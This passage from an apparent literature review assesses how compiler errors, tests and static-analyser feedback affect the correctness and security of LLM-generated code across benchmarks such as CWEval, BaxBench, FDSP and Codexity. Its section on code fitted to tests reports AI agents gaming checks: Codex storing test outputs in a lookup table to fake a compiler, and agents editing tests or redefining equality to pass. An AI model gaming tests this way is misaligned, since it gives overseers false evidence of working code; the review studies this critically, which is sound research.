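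Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran CWEval on 32 models. They compared the share of programs that worked with the share that both worked and were secure. For the newest large model from each of seven developers, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94 per cent of Gemini's programs worked, but only about 66 per cent were also secure. They also describe the benchmark's limits. Its tasks are older than most of the models and may be in their training data, each task asks for a single function, and some weaknesses are tested by only one or two tasks. Passing a test also shows only that a program resists the attack the test's author thought of.

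*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole applications, with 392 tasks that combine 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks. The evaluator runs the generated application in an isolated container and sends it first ordinary requests and then attacks. One task is to build a calculator that accepts expressions such as `2+3`. The shortest solution passes the text to a function that runs it as code, so an attacker can send a command instead of a sum. The evaluator also inspects what the application leaves behind, for example by checking its database for passwords stored as plain text.

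A successful exploit demonstrates a flaw, but a program that withstands every exploit in the benchmark may still be insecure. The benchmark's functional-and-secure rate is therefore an upper bound, and it can be a loose one. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to write new tests and exploits for the same 28 applications, and the new exploits succeeded against more than twice as many programs. For three applications that read files, for example, the original exploits covered only path traversal, while the new ones also covered command injection. The new set missed some flaws too. Of 2,227 working programs, it passed 164 that the original exploits had broken, mostly because it included no check for plain-text passwords.

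The comparison also exposed two incorrect functional tests and two ambiguous task descriptions in BaxBench. Attacks that exhaust the server's memory or processor were often spurious in both sets of exploits, because the task didn't specify how much load the application had to handle. Von Arx and colleagues therefore left such attacks out of their main results.

### Language-model judges and human reviewers

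A language model can judge any program without a test or a rule for each flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called all 42 programs in the hand-checked sample insecure, so it caught all 21 insecure ones, but its verdicts did not distinguish them from the secure ones. Qwen2.5-72B caught 20 of the insecure programs and wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones. It reported that one program leaked sensitive data through its log, although the program had no log.

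Judges do much better when they know which flaw to look for. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judging whether reported findings matched known vulnerabilities agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), GPT-5 compared stated causes of vulnerabilities with verified ones, with an average accuracy of 94.75 per cent. Part of the difference may come from newer models, since Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. But newly generated code has no verified description of its flaws, so these results support using judges to match findings to known flaws, not to declare new code secure.

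Human reviewers can find what analysers miss. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.5 per cent of programs and manual inspection found it in 73.8 per cent. An analyser can also disagree with reviewers about individual programs even when their totals are similar. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares analysers' reports with manual labels for 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. Semgrep's overall rate was close to the human one, but only 65 per cent of its reports and 61 per cent of CodeQL's matched the labels.

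Manual review is slow, and experts disagree about how much coverage is enough. Building one BaxBench-style scenario by hand takes about three hours, while verifying a generated one takes about 15 minutes. When von Arx and colleagues asked reviewers whether a set of exploits adequately covered an application's risks, agreement was low. A reasonable compromise is to use hidden tests and exploits as the main oracle and have people check a random sample of the programs that pass.

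### Two audits

Two audits scored security and function jointly for methods whose original evaluations had mostly scored them separately. Of the audited methods, only PromSec is a loop. SVEN trains numerical vectors that steer the model towards secure code, SafeCoder fine-tunes the model, and CodeGuard+ changes decoding, the step in which a model chooses each next piece of text. The results for these three provide little evidence about whether feedback loops work, although the scoring problems are the same.

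PromSec has a language model write a program and scans it with Bandit. If there are alerts, a separate neural network repairs the code, and the language model turns the repaired code into a new prompt and writes the program again from that prompt. This continues until the alerts are gone or the loop reaches its limit. PromSec thus resembles an outer loop with no inner loop and no tests that the program must pass.

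*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) compared SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on 67 Python tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark. The benchmark's tests check both function and security. According to *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), its builders required each secure reference solution to pass every test and each insecure one to fail at least one security test. The percentages below are out of 670 expected programs, ten per task, so a missing program counts as a failure.

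| Method | Secure by CodeQL | Secure by Bandit | Secure by GPT-4o | Works and is secure by tests | Does not run properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 20.6 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

CodeQL's figures are 7.4 to 21.6 times as high as the test results. Tessa and colleagues say this shows that analysers overstate security, but the ratio reflects both flaws that CodeQL missed and broken code, which it is not designed to detect. For PromSec, about 60 points of the 85-point gap between CodeQL and the tests come from programs that do not run properly, and the rest come from programs that run but fail a functional or security test.

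In one task, PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request. Its program crashed because it treated the request as a Python dictionary, but CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another task, PromSec wrote sound code for generating a key but left out the required function, so the tests had nothing to call. Rewriting the prompt in each round can lose such requirements.

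The audit gives no score for the same models without the three methods, so it cannot show how much of the damage the methods caused. SVEN and SafeCoder ran on small, old models, and PromSec used GPT-3.5. The audit also reports a stricter score, which counts a program only if the analysers, GPT-4o and the tests all agree. For all three methods this score is higher than the score from the tests alone, which is impossible if the rule is stricter, so the test results are more reliable.

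Dai, Xu and Tao did include the unmodified models. They tested all four methods on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each and counted a program as secure only if none of CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit raised an alert. The table gives PromSec's results on one set, BigCodeBench, as percentages.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
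| No alert from Bandit | 75.4 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| No alert from Bearer | 64.5 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8 | 31.7 | 60.4 | 46.2 |
| Passes all tests, no alert from any analyser | 32.2 | 24.5 | 37.7 | 35.6 |

With GPT-3.5, both analysers' figures improved by about nine points, but the combined rate fell by nearly eight. The true combined rates are probably all lower, because the analysers missed many insecure programs in the hand-checked sample.

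Dai, Xu and Tao inspected cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but raised an alert, while its replacement raised none but no longer worked. PromSec turned 43 per cent of the working but insecure programs into such cases, 63 in all. In 58 of them it had removed the vulnerable code, and the other five programs did something unrelated to the task. Removed code was also the most common cause for the other methods, accounting for 60 to 75 per cent of their cases. For one file-handling task, for instance, CodeGuard+ produced only import lines and a function header, which left no code for an analyser to flag. SVEN and CodeGuard+ sometimes produced meaningless output, such as the word "task" repeated many times. Some programs were incomplete. Five of SafeCoder's 20 cases still contained a vulnerability that the analysers had missed.

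PromSec also damaged programs that already worked and raised no alert. Of the ones DeepSeek-Coder wrote, 69.8 per cent still raised no alert afterwards but no longer worked. Accepting a revision only if it passed the visible tests would have kept the original programs wherever those tests covered the lost behaviour. This rule would also have rejected the crashing request function and the missing key function.

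## How much do compiler errors and failed tests improve correctness?

In most experiments, returning compiler errors and failed tests to the model raises the share of correct programs by between a few and 30 percentage points. Much of the variation comes from differences in the model, task difficulty and test quality. Once the loop has produced a working program, keeping only the revisions that pass the visible tests can protect it from later changes that would break it.

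### From Self-Debug to comparisons at equal cost

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-Debug, an early feedback method. It showed a model a few worked examples of debugging, then ran the model's program and returned the results for up to ten rounds. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the model saw one of the three tests for each problem. With test results as feedback, GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 72.8 to 80.6 per cent.

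The content of the feedback mattered more when GPT-4 translated C++ programs into Python, a task on which all ten tests were visible. Feedback that a program was wrong, with no further detail, raised accuracy from 77.3 to 80.9 per cent. Accuracy reached 88.8 per cent when the feedback included the test results, and 90.4 per cent when GPT-4 also explained its own code. Without running the tests, accuracy was at most 78.4 per cent, because the model too often accepted wrong first answers as correct.

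These figures compare several model calls with one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether fresh drafts would do as well as repairs for the same number of programs. Kadam later asked the same question about loops with a static analyser. Olausson and colleagues used 300 problems from APPS, a set of interview and contest problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each ten times, the ratio fell to 0.97. Varied first drafts therefore helped more than repeated repairs of the same program. GPT-4's own diagnoses also limited its repairs. When people explained the bugs instead, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3 to 52.6 per cent.

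Newer models make somewhat better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave four models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 per cent of the problems by repairing its code and 90.9 per cent by writing independent drafts, a difference of four problems. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, and Qwen3 32B did equally well with both methods. The small Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent drafts, solving 79.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent by repair.

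Repair used fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, but the comparison is unfair because repair stopped at the first program that passed, while the other method generated five drafts for every problem. The drafts were also more random than the repairs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the error messages.

### LLMLOOP stage by stage

LLMLOOP shows which kinds of feedback contribute most. Ravi and colleagues ran it on the 164 Java problems of HumanEval-X with GPT-4o-mini, ten times per problem and with up to five retries in each loop. The model could use the example tests for repair, and the researchers checked the results against separate hidden tests. The table gives the average number of problems solved after each stage, in the order of the five loops.

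| Stage | What the model receives | Problems solved | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one call | The task | 117.5 | 71.6 |
| 1. Compilation | Compiler errors | 125.3 | 76.4 |
| 2. Given tests | Failed tests and stack traces | 130.4 | 79.5 |
| 3. Static analysis | Rule violations found by PMD | 130.5 | 79.6 |
| 4 and 5, with tests written by the model | Failed tests, then faults the tests missed | 132.5 | 80.8 |
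| 4 and 5, repeated with tests from EvoSuite | Faults the tests missed | 132.6 | 80.9 |

The fourth loop generates new tests, and the fifth improves them by mutation testing. A tool called PIT inserts small faults into the program and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they have missed a fault, and the loop gives that fault to the model so it can strengthen them.

Of the 15.1 additional problems solved, the compilation loop accounted for 7.8 and the given tests for 5.1. The static-analysis loop added 0.1, which is negligible given a standard deviation of about three problems between runs. This is unsurprising, since PMD looks for flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers. Ravi and colleagues don't report the number of PMD violations, so we can't tell whether this loop made the code cleaner.

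EvoSuite's automatically generated tests also barely improved correctness. They record what the program already does, so it passes them by construction and they cannot reveal bugs in the draft. They might be more useful in an outer loop, where they could show that a security edit had changed the program's behaviour, though someone would still have to decide whether the change was wanted.

The chance that at least one of ten runs solved a problem was 76.2 per cent for the baseline and 90.2 per cent for LLMLOOP. This 14-point difference probably overstates the value of the feedback. By default the model starts at temperature 0, which makes repeated drafts nearly identical, and LLMLOOP raises the temperature when errors persist, so some of the gain may come from more varied drafts. The baseline also had only one model call per run.

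### Why compiler errors are easier to act on

A single edit, such as adding a missing import, may fix a compiler error, whereas after a failed test the model has to find the mistake itself. In Arimbur's HumanEval experiment, models eventually repaired about 77 per cent of programs with an undefined name and 66 per cent of those with a syntax error, but only 45 per cent of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

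*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 32 difficult problems from the practice site LeetCode. The next attempt passed more tests after 15 of 17 compiler errors, but after only 407 of 1,184 wrong answers (34 per cent) and 46 of 230 timeouts (20 per cent). This measure is lenient because a program can pass more tests and still be wrong. On one problem, all ten of DeepSeek-R1's attempts timed out despite passing more than 99 per cent of the tests. The feedback included an instruction to make the algorithm faster but did not identify which part was slow.

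Fixing a compiler error often reveals another fault. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs in C, C++, Java and Rust that failed to compile or crashed. Feedback removed about 80 per cent of missing-import errors, but only 12.4 per cent of the programs with such an error then passed every test. For other compiler errors, this share ranged from 5 to 15 per cent. Crashes were harder to fix. After revision, most of these programs crashed again or failed to compile, and fewer than 10 per cent passed every test.

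These results look much worse than LLMLOOP's, where compiler feedback brought the largest gain. Task difficulty probably explains the difference. LLMLOOP used HumanEval-X, whose short programs often work once they compile, whereas Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems and mostly small models.

The programming language also affects which faults the inner loop can detect. Numeric overflow, in which a result is too large for its type, caused 44 per cent of the crashes in Rust but about 4 per cent in C++. Rust's debug mode stops the program when this happens, while C and C++ normally continue with a wrong value. So a C program can pass its tests and reach the security stage with an overflow that an attacker might exploit.

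### How the gain depends on the model

Arimbur tested seven models and found that allowing up to four repairs raised the share of solved problems by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repairs produced at least three-quarters of the gain. The same tests guided the repairs and judged the final programs, so the gains on hidden tests would probably be smaller.

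Stronger models repair a larger share of their failures, but they have fewer to repair. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 16 of its 22 failed HumanEval programs and Llama 3.1 8B fixed 16 of 54, so both gained 9.8 points. The possible gain shrinks as first drafts improve. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on CWEval left only about six points for an inner loop to gain.

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to benefit more from a failed test. In Zhang and Kothari's experiment, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, passed more tests on the next attempt after 56 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with 27 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini.

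A large gain can also reflect an avoidable problem with the first draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, but its first answers sometimes mixed reasoning with code, and the extraction software could not always separate them. Some of its repairs may therefore have corrected only the format.

### Tests that cover too little

The outer loop treats a program as correct when it passes the visible tests. How often this is a mistake depends partly on how many cases the tests cover. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, scored programs on MBPP and on MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests. On MBPP, 91.5 per cent of GPT-4o's first drafts passed, compared with 76.5 per cent on MBPP+, so about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong.

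In those cases, an outer loop that relied on the original tests would start its security repairs from an incorrect program. At most five-sixths of the programs that reached the security stage could end up both functional and secure, unless a security edit also fixed the bug.

### Tests that are wrong

Many tasks come without tests, so the model has to write its own. Chen, Tao and colleagues asked four models for ten tests per problem. Between 77 and 90 per cent of the expected outputs were correct, but one wrong expected output is enough to make a correct program fail. Only 44 to 59 per cent of the test suites had every expected output right.

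Repairing code against tests that the model wrote itself can make the code less correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts passed 89.0 per cent of the time on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. After two rounds of repair using details of failures on its own tests, the pass rate fell to 79.3 per cent. With the benchmark's tests as feedback, it rose to 94.5 per cent.

Tests with wrong expected outputs do the most damage on easy tasks, where most drafts are already correct. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are correct and half of all test suites contain a wrong expected output. About 45 correct programs then fail their tests, compared with at most 10 incorrect ones, so most failure reports push the model to change correct code. On harder tasks, more of the failures come from errors in the code. GPT-4o gained about three points on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench when the only feedback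 it received was whether its program had passed its own tests.

Leaving out the details generally reduced the damage, since the model then had no wrong output to imitate. Showing the model the values of variables as the program ran, without saying whether it had passed, raised GPT-4o's score on MBPP+ from 76.5 to 79.1 per cent, although Llama 3 70B's fell slightly. A loop can also use generated tests to choose between programs. CodeT, described in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), ranks them by their agreement with the tests, so one wrong test need not cause the model to rewrite a correct program.

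In the nested loop, a wrong test can prevent security repair, because a correct draft that keeps failing never reaches the analyser. If the model instead changes the program to satisfy the test, the gate will reject any later edit that corrects the mistake. A wrong test may even require a vulnerability. For example, if a test for `archive` passes only when `../notes.txt` works, the gate will reject every edit that confines users to their own folder.

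### Code fitted to the tests

A correct test suite can still mislead if the model writes code that passes the tests without doing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, by subtracting the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them in ways that the task description required.

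Every model came close to passing all the visible tests, but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests with each of three search methods for controlling revisions. Large gaps were more common on larger tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

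The most extreme case was a C compiler written by OpenAI's Codex agent. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up answers in this table, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search method selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

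Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed all its visible tests and only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns that came from joining two tables. This is closer to poor design than to cheating, and the program would still pass a check based on the visible tests.

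Adding visible tests that combined features helped on some tasks. It cut the gap for the database task from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates deliberate shortcuts by giving agents tests that contradict the task description, so they can pass only by violating the description. Some agents edited the tests, and others changed how a comparison such as `==` works so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the expected one. Denying agents write access to the tests prevents the edits but not the altered comparisons, which can be part of the program itself.

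An outer loop can make code that stores test answers harder to notice. A static analyser may find little to flag in a table of answers, so the program may pass the tests, raise no alerts and leave the loop after one analysis. The gate would also reject a later, real implementation that failed even one visible test the table passes.

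## What have loops with a static analyser achieved?

In six systems published between 2023 and 2026, sending a static analyser's alerts back to the model usually cut the share of programs flagged by that analyser by more than half. There is much less evidence that the revised programs are secure or still do what the task asks. The experiments usually scored the programs with the same analyser that had guided the repairs, which is circular, and none of them measured the share of programs that were both functional and secure.

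*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2023) introduced Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP) for Python programs. *Codexity* (Kim, Fan and colleagues, 2024) and *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2024) dealt with C. Blyth and colleagues (2025) worked on Python and added tests to the loop. In 2026 a group at Pennsylvania State University published two versions of a system for C that combines the compiler GCC, CodeQL, the path-exploring tool KLEE and a store of earlier repairs. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* describes the January version, and Sriram and colleagues describe the July version.

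| System | Models | Tasks | Feedback from | Limit | Gate | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 34B | 741 Python tasks in three sets | Bandit | 9 revisions | None | Bandit, CodeQL |
| Codexity | GPT-3.5 | 90 C prompts, 11 programs each | Infer, Cppcheck | 3 revisions | None | Infer, Cppcheck |
| Dolcetti and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | 89 C tasks | Unit tests or Infer | 6 revisions | None | The same tests or Infer |
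| Blyth and colleagues | GPT-4o | 470 Python tasks | Bandit, Pylint, tests | 10 rounds | Tests, then weighted alerts | Bandit, Pylint, the same tests |
| January 2026 version | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, CodeLlama 7B | 3,242 short C and C++ programs | GCC, CodeQL, KLEE | 3 attempts | None described | GCC, CodeQL, KLEE |
| July 2026 version | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, CodeLlama 7B | 5,000 C tasks | GCC, CodeQL | 3 repairs | Best quality score | GCC, CodeQL, KLEE |

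All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe the loops better than they describe what current models can do.

### Several possible fixes for one report

In a brief first stage, FDSP runs the function the model has written. If the function stops with an error, the model receives the error message and corrects the code. Bandit then checks the function. If it raises alerts, the model reads the report and proposes three fixes. The model tries each fix in up to three revisions, and the loop stops as soon as Bandit reports nothing.

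One task is to write a function that counts the rows in a database table, given the table's name. GPT-4's function inserted the name directly into an SQL query, and Bandit warned of a possible SQL injection. GPT-4 then suggested passing the name separately through a placeholder, accepting only valid table names, or accepting only names on an approved list. Having several suggestions helps here because the first would fail in SQLite, the database in this task, which does not allow placeholders for table names.

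Alrashedy and colleagues compared FDSP with simpler methods on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 tasks they collected from Stack Overflow. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's programs that each analyser flagged.

| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2 | 17.9 |
| Ask the model to fix any security issue it finds | 25.1 | 9.6 |
| Send Bandit's report | 9.3 | 9.1 |
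| Have the model explain Bandit's report first | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| FDSP | 7.4 | 7.7 |

FDSP did 17.7 percentage points better than simply asking the model to look for problems when measured with Bandit, but only 1.9 points better, or about nine programs, when measured with CodeQL. On each of the two smaller sets, LLMSecEval and SecurityEval, CodeQL flagged about three fewer of GPT-4's programs after the simple request than after FDSP. With the weaker models, CodeQL flagged fewer programs after FDSP than after the simple request in five of six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

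The journal version, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues, 2025), reports that the share of programs flagged fell by up to 33 per cent with Bandit and 12 per cent with CodeQL. Both figures are percentage points. CodeQL flagged fewer programs to begin with, so its rate could not have fallen by 33 points. In relative terms, the rate for GPT-4 fell by 82 per cent with Bandit and 57 per cent with CodeQL, a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest. The 12-point figure is also doubtful. It seems to come from GPT-3.5, for which the results list a fall of 11.7 points but rates of 13.2 per cent before and 5.7 per cent after, a difference of only 7.5 points.

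The journal article adds a check with Semgrep, which flagged 12.1 per cent of GPT-4's drafts, 8.0 per cent of the programs after the simple request and 0.6 per cent after FDSP. This supports FDSP, but Semgrep and Bandit both mostly match patterns, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. The article also describes unit tests for all 470 programs. Of the 189 that FDSP revised, 182 passed, and Alrashedy and colleagues attribute the seven failures to the revisions. If these tests are adequate, FDSP rarely breaks a program, even without a gate.

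The extra proposals take a lot of time and money for what they add. An average program took 42 seconds with FDSP and 9 seconds with Bandit's report alone, and a full run cost 25 dollars instead of 5. With FDSP, Bandit flagged about nine fewer programs out of 470 and CodeQL about seven fewer. With one proposal instead of three, Bandit flagged 10.0 per cent of programs and CodeQL 8.7 per cent, so most of FDSP's improvement over the first draft does not depend on having several proposals.

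None of these comparisons used attacks to check whether the programs were secure, but Lunghi and colleagues later reran FDSP against security tests and working exploits.

### A gate that protects only working programs

Blyth and colleagues used the same 470 tasks with a gate based on tests. Their loop writes each alert into the program itself: a description goes above the flagged code, and markers show where the problem starts and ends. GPT-4o then returns a complete new program. The gate compares programs by a fitness score. If δ(S) is the sum of the weights of all the issues in program S, then

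f(S) = −δ(S) if S passes every test, and −∞ if it does not.

Suppose a working program has one high-severity security alert (weight 30) and two style problems (weight 3 each). Its fitness is −36. A revision that removes the alert but introduces three more style problems scores −15, so the loop keeps it. A revision that fails a test scores −∞, even if the analyser finds no issues, so the loop rejects it.

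This matters even for a one-line repair. For the row-counting task, GPT-4o's draft and its proposed fix contained lines equivalent to these:

```python
# Draft: Bandit raises an alert
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")

# Proposed fix: no alert, but SQLite rejects the query
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The second version fails for every table, but the program does not crash because the surrounding code catches the error and prints a message. Blyth and colleagues present this as an example of the model resolving the flagged issues, but the code would fail any test that counts the rows of a real table. FDSP has no tests in its loop, so the same edit would end the search because Bandit would have nothing left to report.

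A correct repair might compare the table name with the tables that exist and then insert it into the query. Bandit could still flag that program, because its rule checks how the code builds the query, not whether an earlier line has validated the name. This may account for some of FDSP's apparent failures. When Alrashedy and colleagues inspected 30 of GPT-4's flagged programs by hand, seven still had alerts after repair, three of them for SQL injection, although the model had proposed valid fixes for all seven.

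The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell by about two-thirds, and the share that passed every test rose by about ten percentage points, from 36–38 per cent to 47–48 per cent. Most of this gain probably came from test feedback, since the loop added error details to the prompt whenever a program failed.

More than half of the final programs still failed a test, which weakens the gate. When the current program and its revision both fail, both have a fitness of −∞, and the loop keeps the one with the lower total alert weight. A revision can therefore lose most of its remaining functions and still be kept.

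A revision can even score better than the draft it replaces because it is no longer valid Python. Suppose a draft fails one test, has a high-severity alert and lacks a description at the top of the file, for a total weight of 33. If a revision leaves a bracket unclosed, Bandit cannot analyse it and Pylint reports only the syntax error, which has a weight of 3. Unless the loop handles such files separately, it selects the broken revision. Blyth and colleagues counted 189 cases in which a revision introduced a syntax error, and syntax errors were among the ten most common issues left at the end. Ranking failed programs by the number of tests they pass, before considering alerts, would largely prevent this.

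Blyth and colleagues report the share of programs that passed every test and the share that raised no Bandit alert, but not the share that did both. When the loop sent two issues per round, 46.6 per cent of the final programs passed every test and 86.6 per cent raised no alert, so between 33.2 and 46.6 per cent did both. For the first drafts, the range is 0 to 36.7 per cent. The combined share therefore probably rose, but the ranges overlap slightly, so the results do not prove it.

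These pass rates are also hard to compare with those in the FDSP article, where about 95 per cent of GPT-4's programs passed. Many of the task descriptions leave out the function name that the benchmark's tests expect, so Blyth and colleagues had to ask the model to infer it. Some programs may therefore have failed only because the model inferred the wrong name. Alrashedy and colleagues instead wrote tests for each generated program and replaced databases and other outside services with simulated ones. Such tests could miss the placeholder error, because a simulated database may accept a query that SQLite rejects.

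Where a task has no tests, another model can screen the revisions, though this gives no guarantee comparable to a passed test. Kadam describes CORE, a system in which one model suggests revisions based on the analyser's rule and its recommended fix. The analyser discards the revisions that still raise the alert, and a second model ranks the others as a code reviewer would. According to Blyth and colleagues, CORE resolved 59.2 per cent of the security problems in an evaluation on 765 Python files, and the ranking cut the number of bad revisions that got through by 25.8 per cent.

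### Finding a flaw and fixing one

Codexity is now mainly of historical interest. It sends GPT-3.5 the alerts from two C analysers, Infer and Cppcheck, and prompts it to correct the program. One draft used `scanf("%s", query)` to read text into a 50-character buffer, so longer input would overwrite neighbouring memory. After the alert, the model changed `%s` to `%49s`, which limits the input to 49 characters.

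With up to three rounds of feedback, the share of flagged programs fell from 75.9 to 15.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues describe this as preventing 60 per cent of vulnerabilities, but the fall is 60 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of 79 per cent. They chose the 90 prompts because GPT-3.5 had already answered them with flagged code, so the initial rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Nearly half of the original 1,645 alerts concerned null pointers, which cause crashes more often than they let an attacker in. The study included no functional tests.

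Codexity also had a cheaper mode without repair rounds. A small local model writes a draft, and GPT-3.5 receives the alerts on that draft before it writes its own program. This is an early example of putting security information in the first prompt. With StarCoder as the local model, it lowered the flagged share to 39.3 per cent and added about six seconds per program. The improvement was about three-fifths of what the full loop achieved.

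A loop would not need an analyser if models could find their own flaws, so Dolcetti and colleagues tested detection separately from repair. They translated 100 short Python problems from MBPP into C and kept the 89 for which all four models wrote code that compiled, giving 356 programs. Of these, 201 passed all their unit tests. Infer reported 44 flaws in 28 programs, and a manual check found that five were false alarms.

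Each model then judged and repaired programs by all four models, without knowing which model had written them. For detection, the model had to say whether a program contained a given type of flaw. There were 25 flaws to find, counting each type once per program and excluding false alarms. For repair, the model received one failed test or one Infer alert at a time, with up to six attempts.

| Model | Flaws detected (of 25) | Incorrect programs repaired (of 155) | Infer alerts removed |
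|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 23 | 20 | 24 of 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 63 | 29 of 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 92 | 39 of 44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 | 51 | 39 of 44 |

Gemma's 23 detections are worth little because it answered "yes" to most questions, and at most 4 per cent of its warnings about any one model's programs were right. Llama 3 8B almost always answered "no". The models were hardly better at judging correctness. Llama 3 70B was right about 64 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for simply calling every program correct.

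Repair went much better. Llama 3 70B had detected only five of the 25 flaws, yet it removed 39 of 44 alerts once Infer had pointed them out. These results support using an external analyser, at least with models of this generation. Security repairs also succeeded more often than correctness repairs. The likely reason is that the alerts named a line and a simple remedy, such as checking that a pointer is not null before using it, and the prompt included instructions for each type. A failed test left the model to find the cause itself. (Dolcetti and colleagues give Llama 3 70B's correctness total as 96 in their text, but their detailed results add up to 92.)

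The four models together left 39 alerts in place, and a manual check found that only one was a real flaw. At most 20 of the other 38 were false alarms from the start, five for each model. If the manual checks are right, at least 18 alerts therefore began as real flaws and became false alarms, because a model had made the code safe in a way that Infer could not detect. A loop that required a clean report would have kept changing those programs for no benefit.

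Dolcetti and colleagues evaluated correctness and security separately. They assessed the security repairs with Infer and by hand, not with the unit tests, so the removal of 39 alerts does not show whether the programs still worked.

### A compiler, CodeQL and KLEE in one loop

The two systems from Pennsylvania State University, unlike the others, reuse earlier repairs. In the January version, a small language-processing model first searches a database for successful repairs of similar tasks and adds them to the prompt. The code-writing model then has up to three attempts, and each new prompt includes the combined messages from GCC, KLEE and CodeQL. A program that passes every check goes into the database for use in later tasks.

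The table gives the percentage of programs with each kind of error. "Fails KLEE" means a program compiles but fails the checks in its KLEE test harness.

| Error | DeepSeek-Coder before | DeepSeek-Coder after | CodeLlama before | CodeLlama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 39.79 | 20.43 | 49.71 | 28.72 |
| CodeQL security alert | 36.35 | 1.45 | 58.55 | 22.19 |
| Fails KLEE | 60.09 | 5.72 | 19.98 | 12.18 |

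About 78 to 80 per cent of DeepSeek-Coder's final programs compiled and raised no alert, since 20.43 per cent did not compile and 1.45 per cent raised an alert. The reported "security-clean" rate of 98.6 per cent excludes only the programs with an alert, but the lack of an alert does not make a program that fails to compile secure.

The denominators are also unclear. Before repair, 49.71 per cent of CodeLlama's programs did not compile and 58.55 per cent had an alert. These add up to 108 per cent, so either CodeQL flagged some programs that did not compile, or the second figure is a share of a smaller group. If DeepSeek-Coder's initial figures are shares of all programs, 99.88 per cent of its programs either did not compile or failed KLEE. That seems unlikely for short exercises unless the harness itself caused many of the failures.

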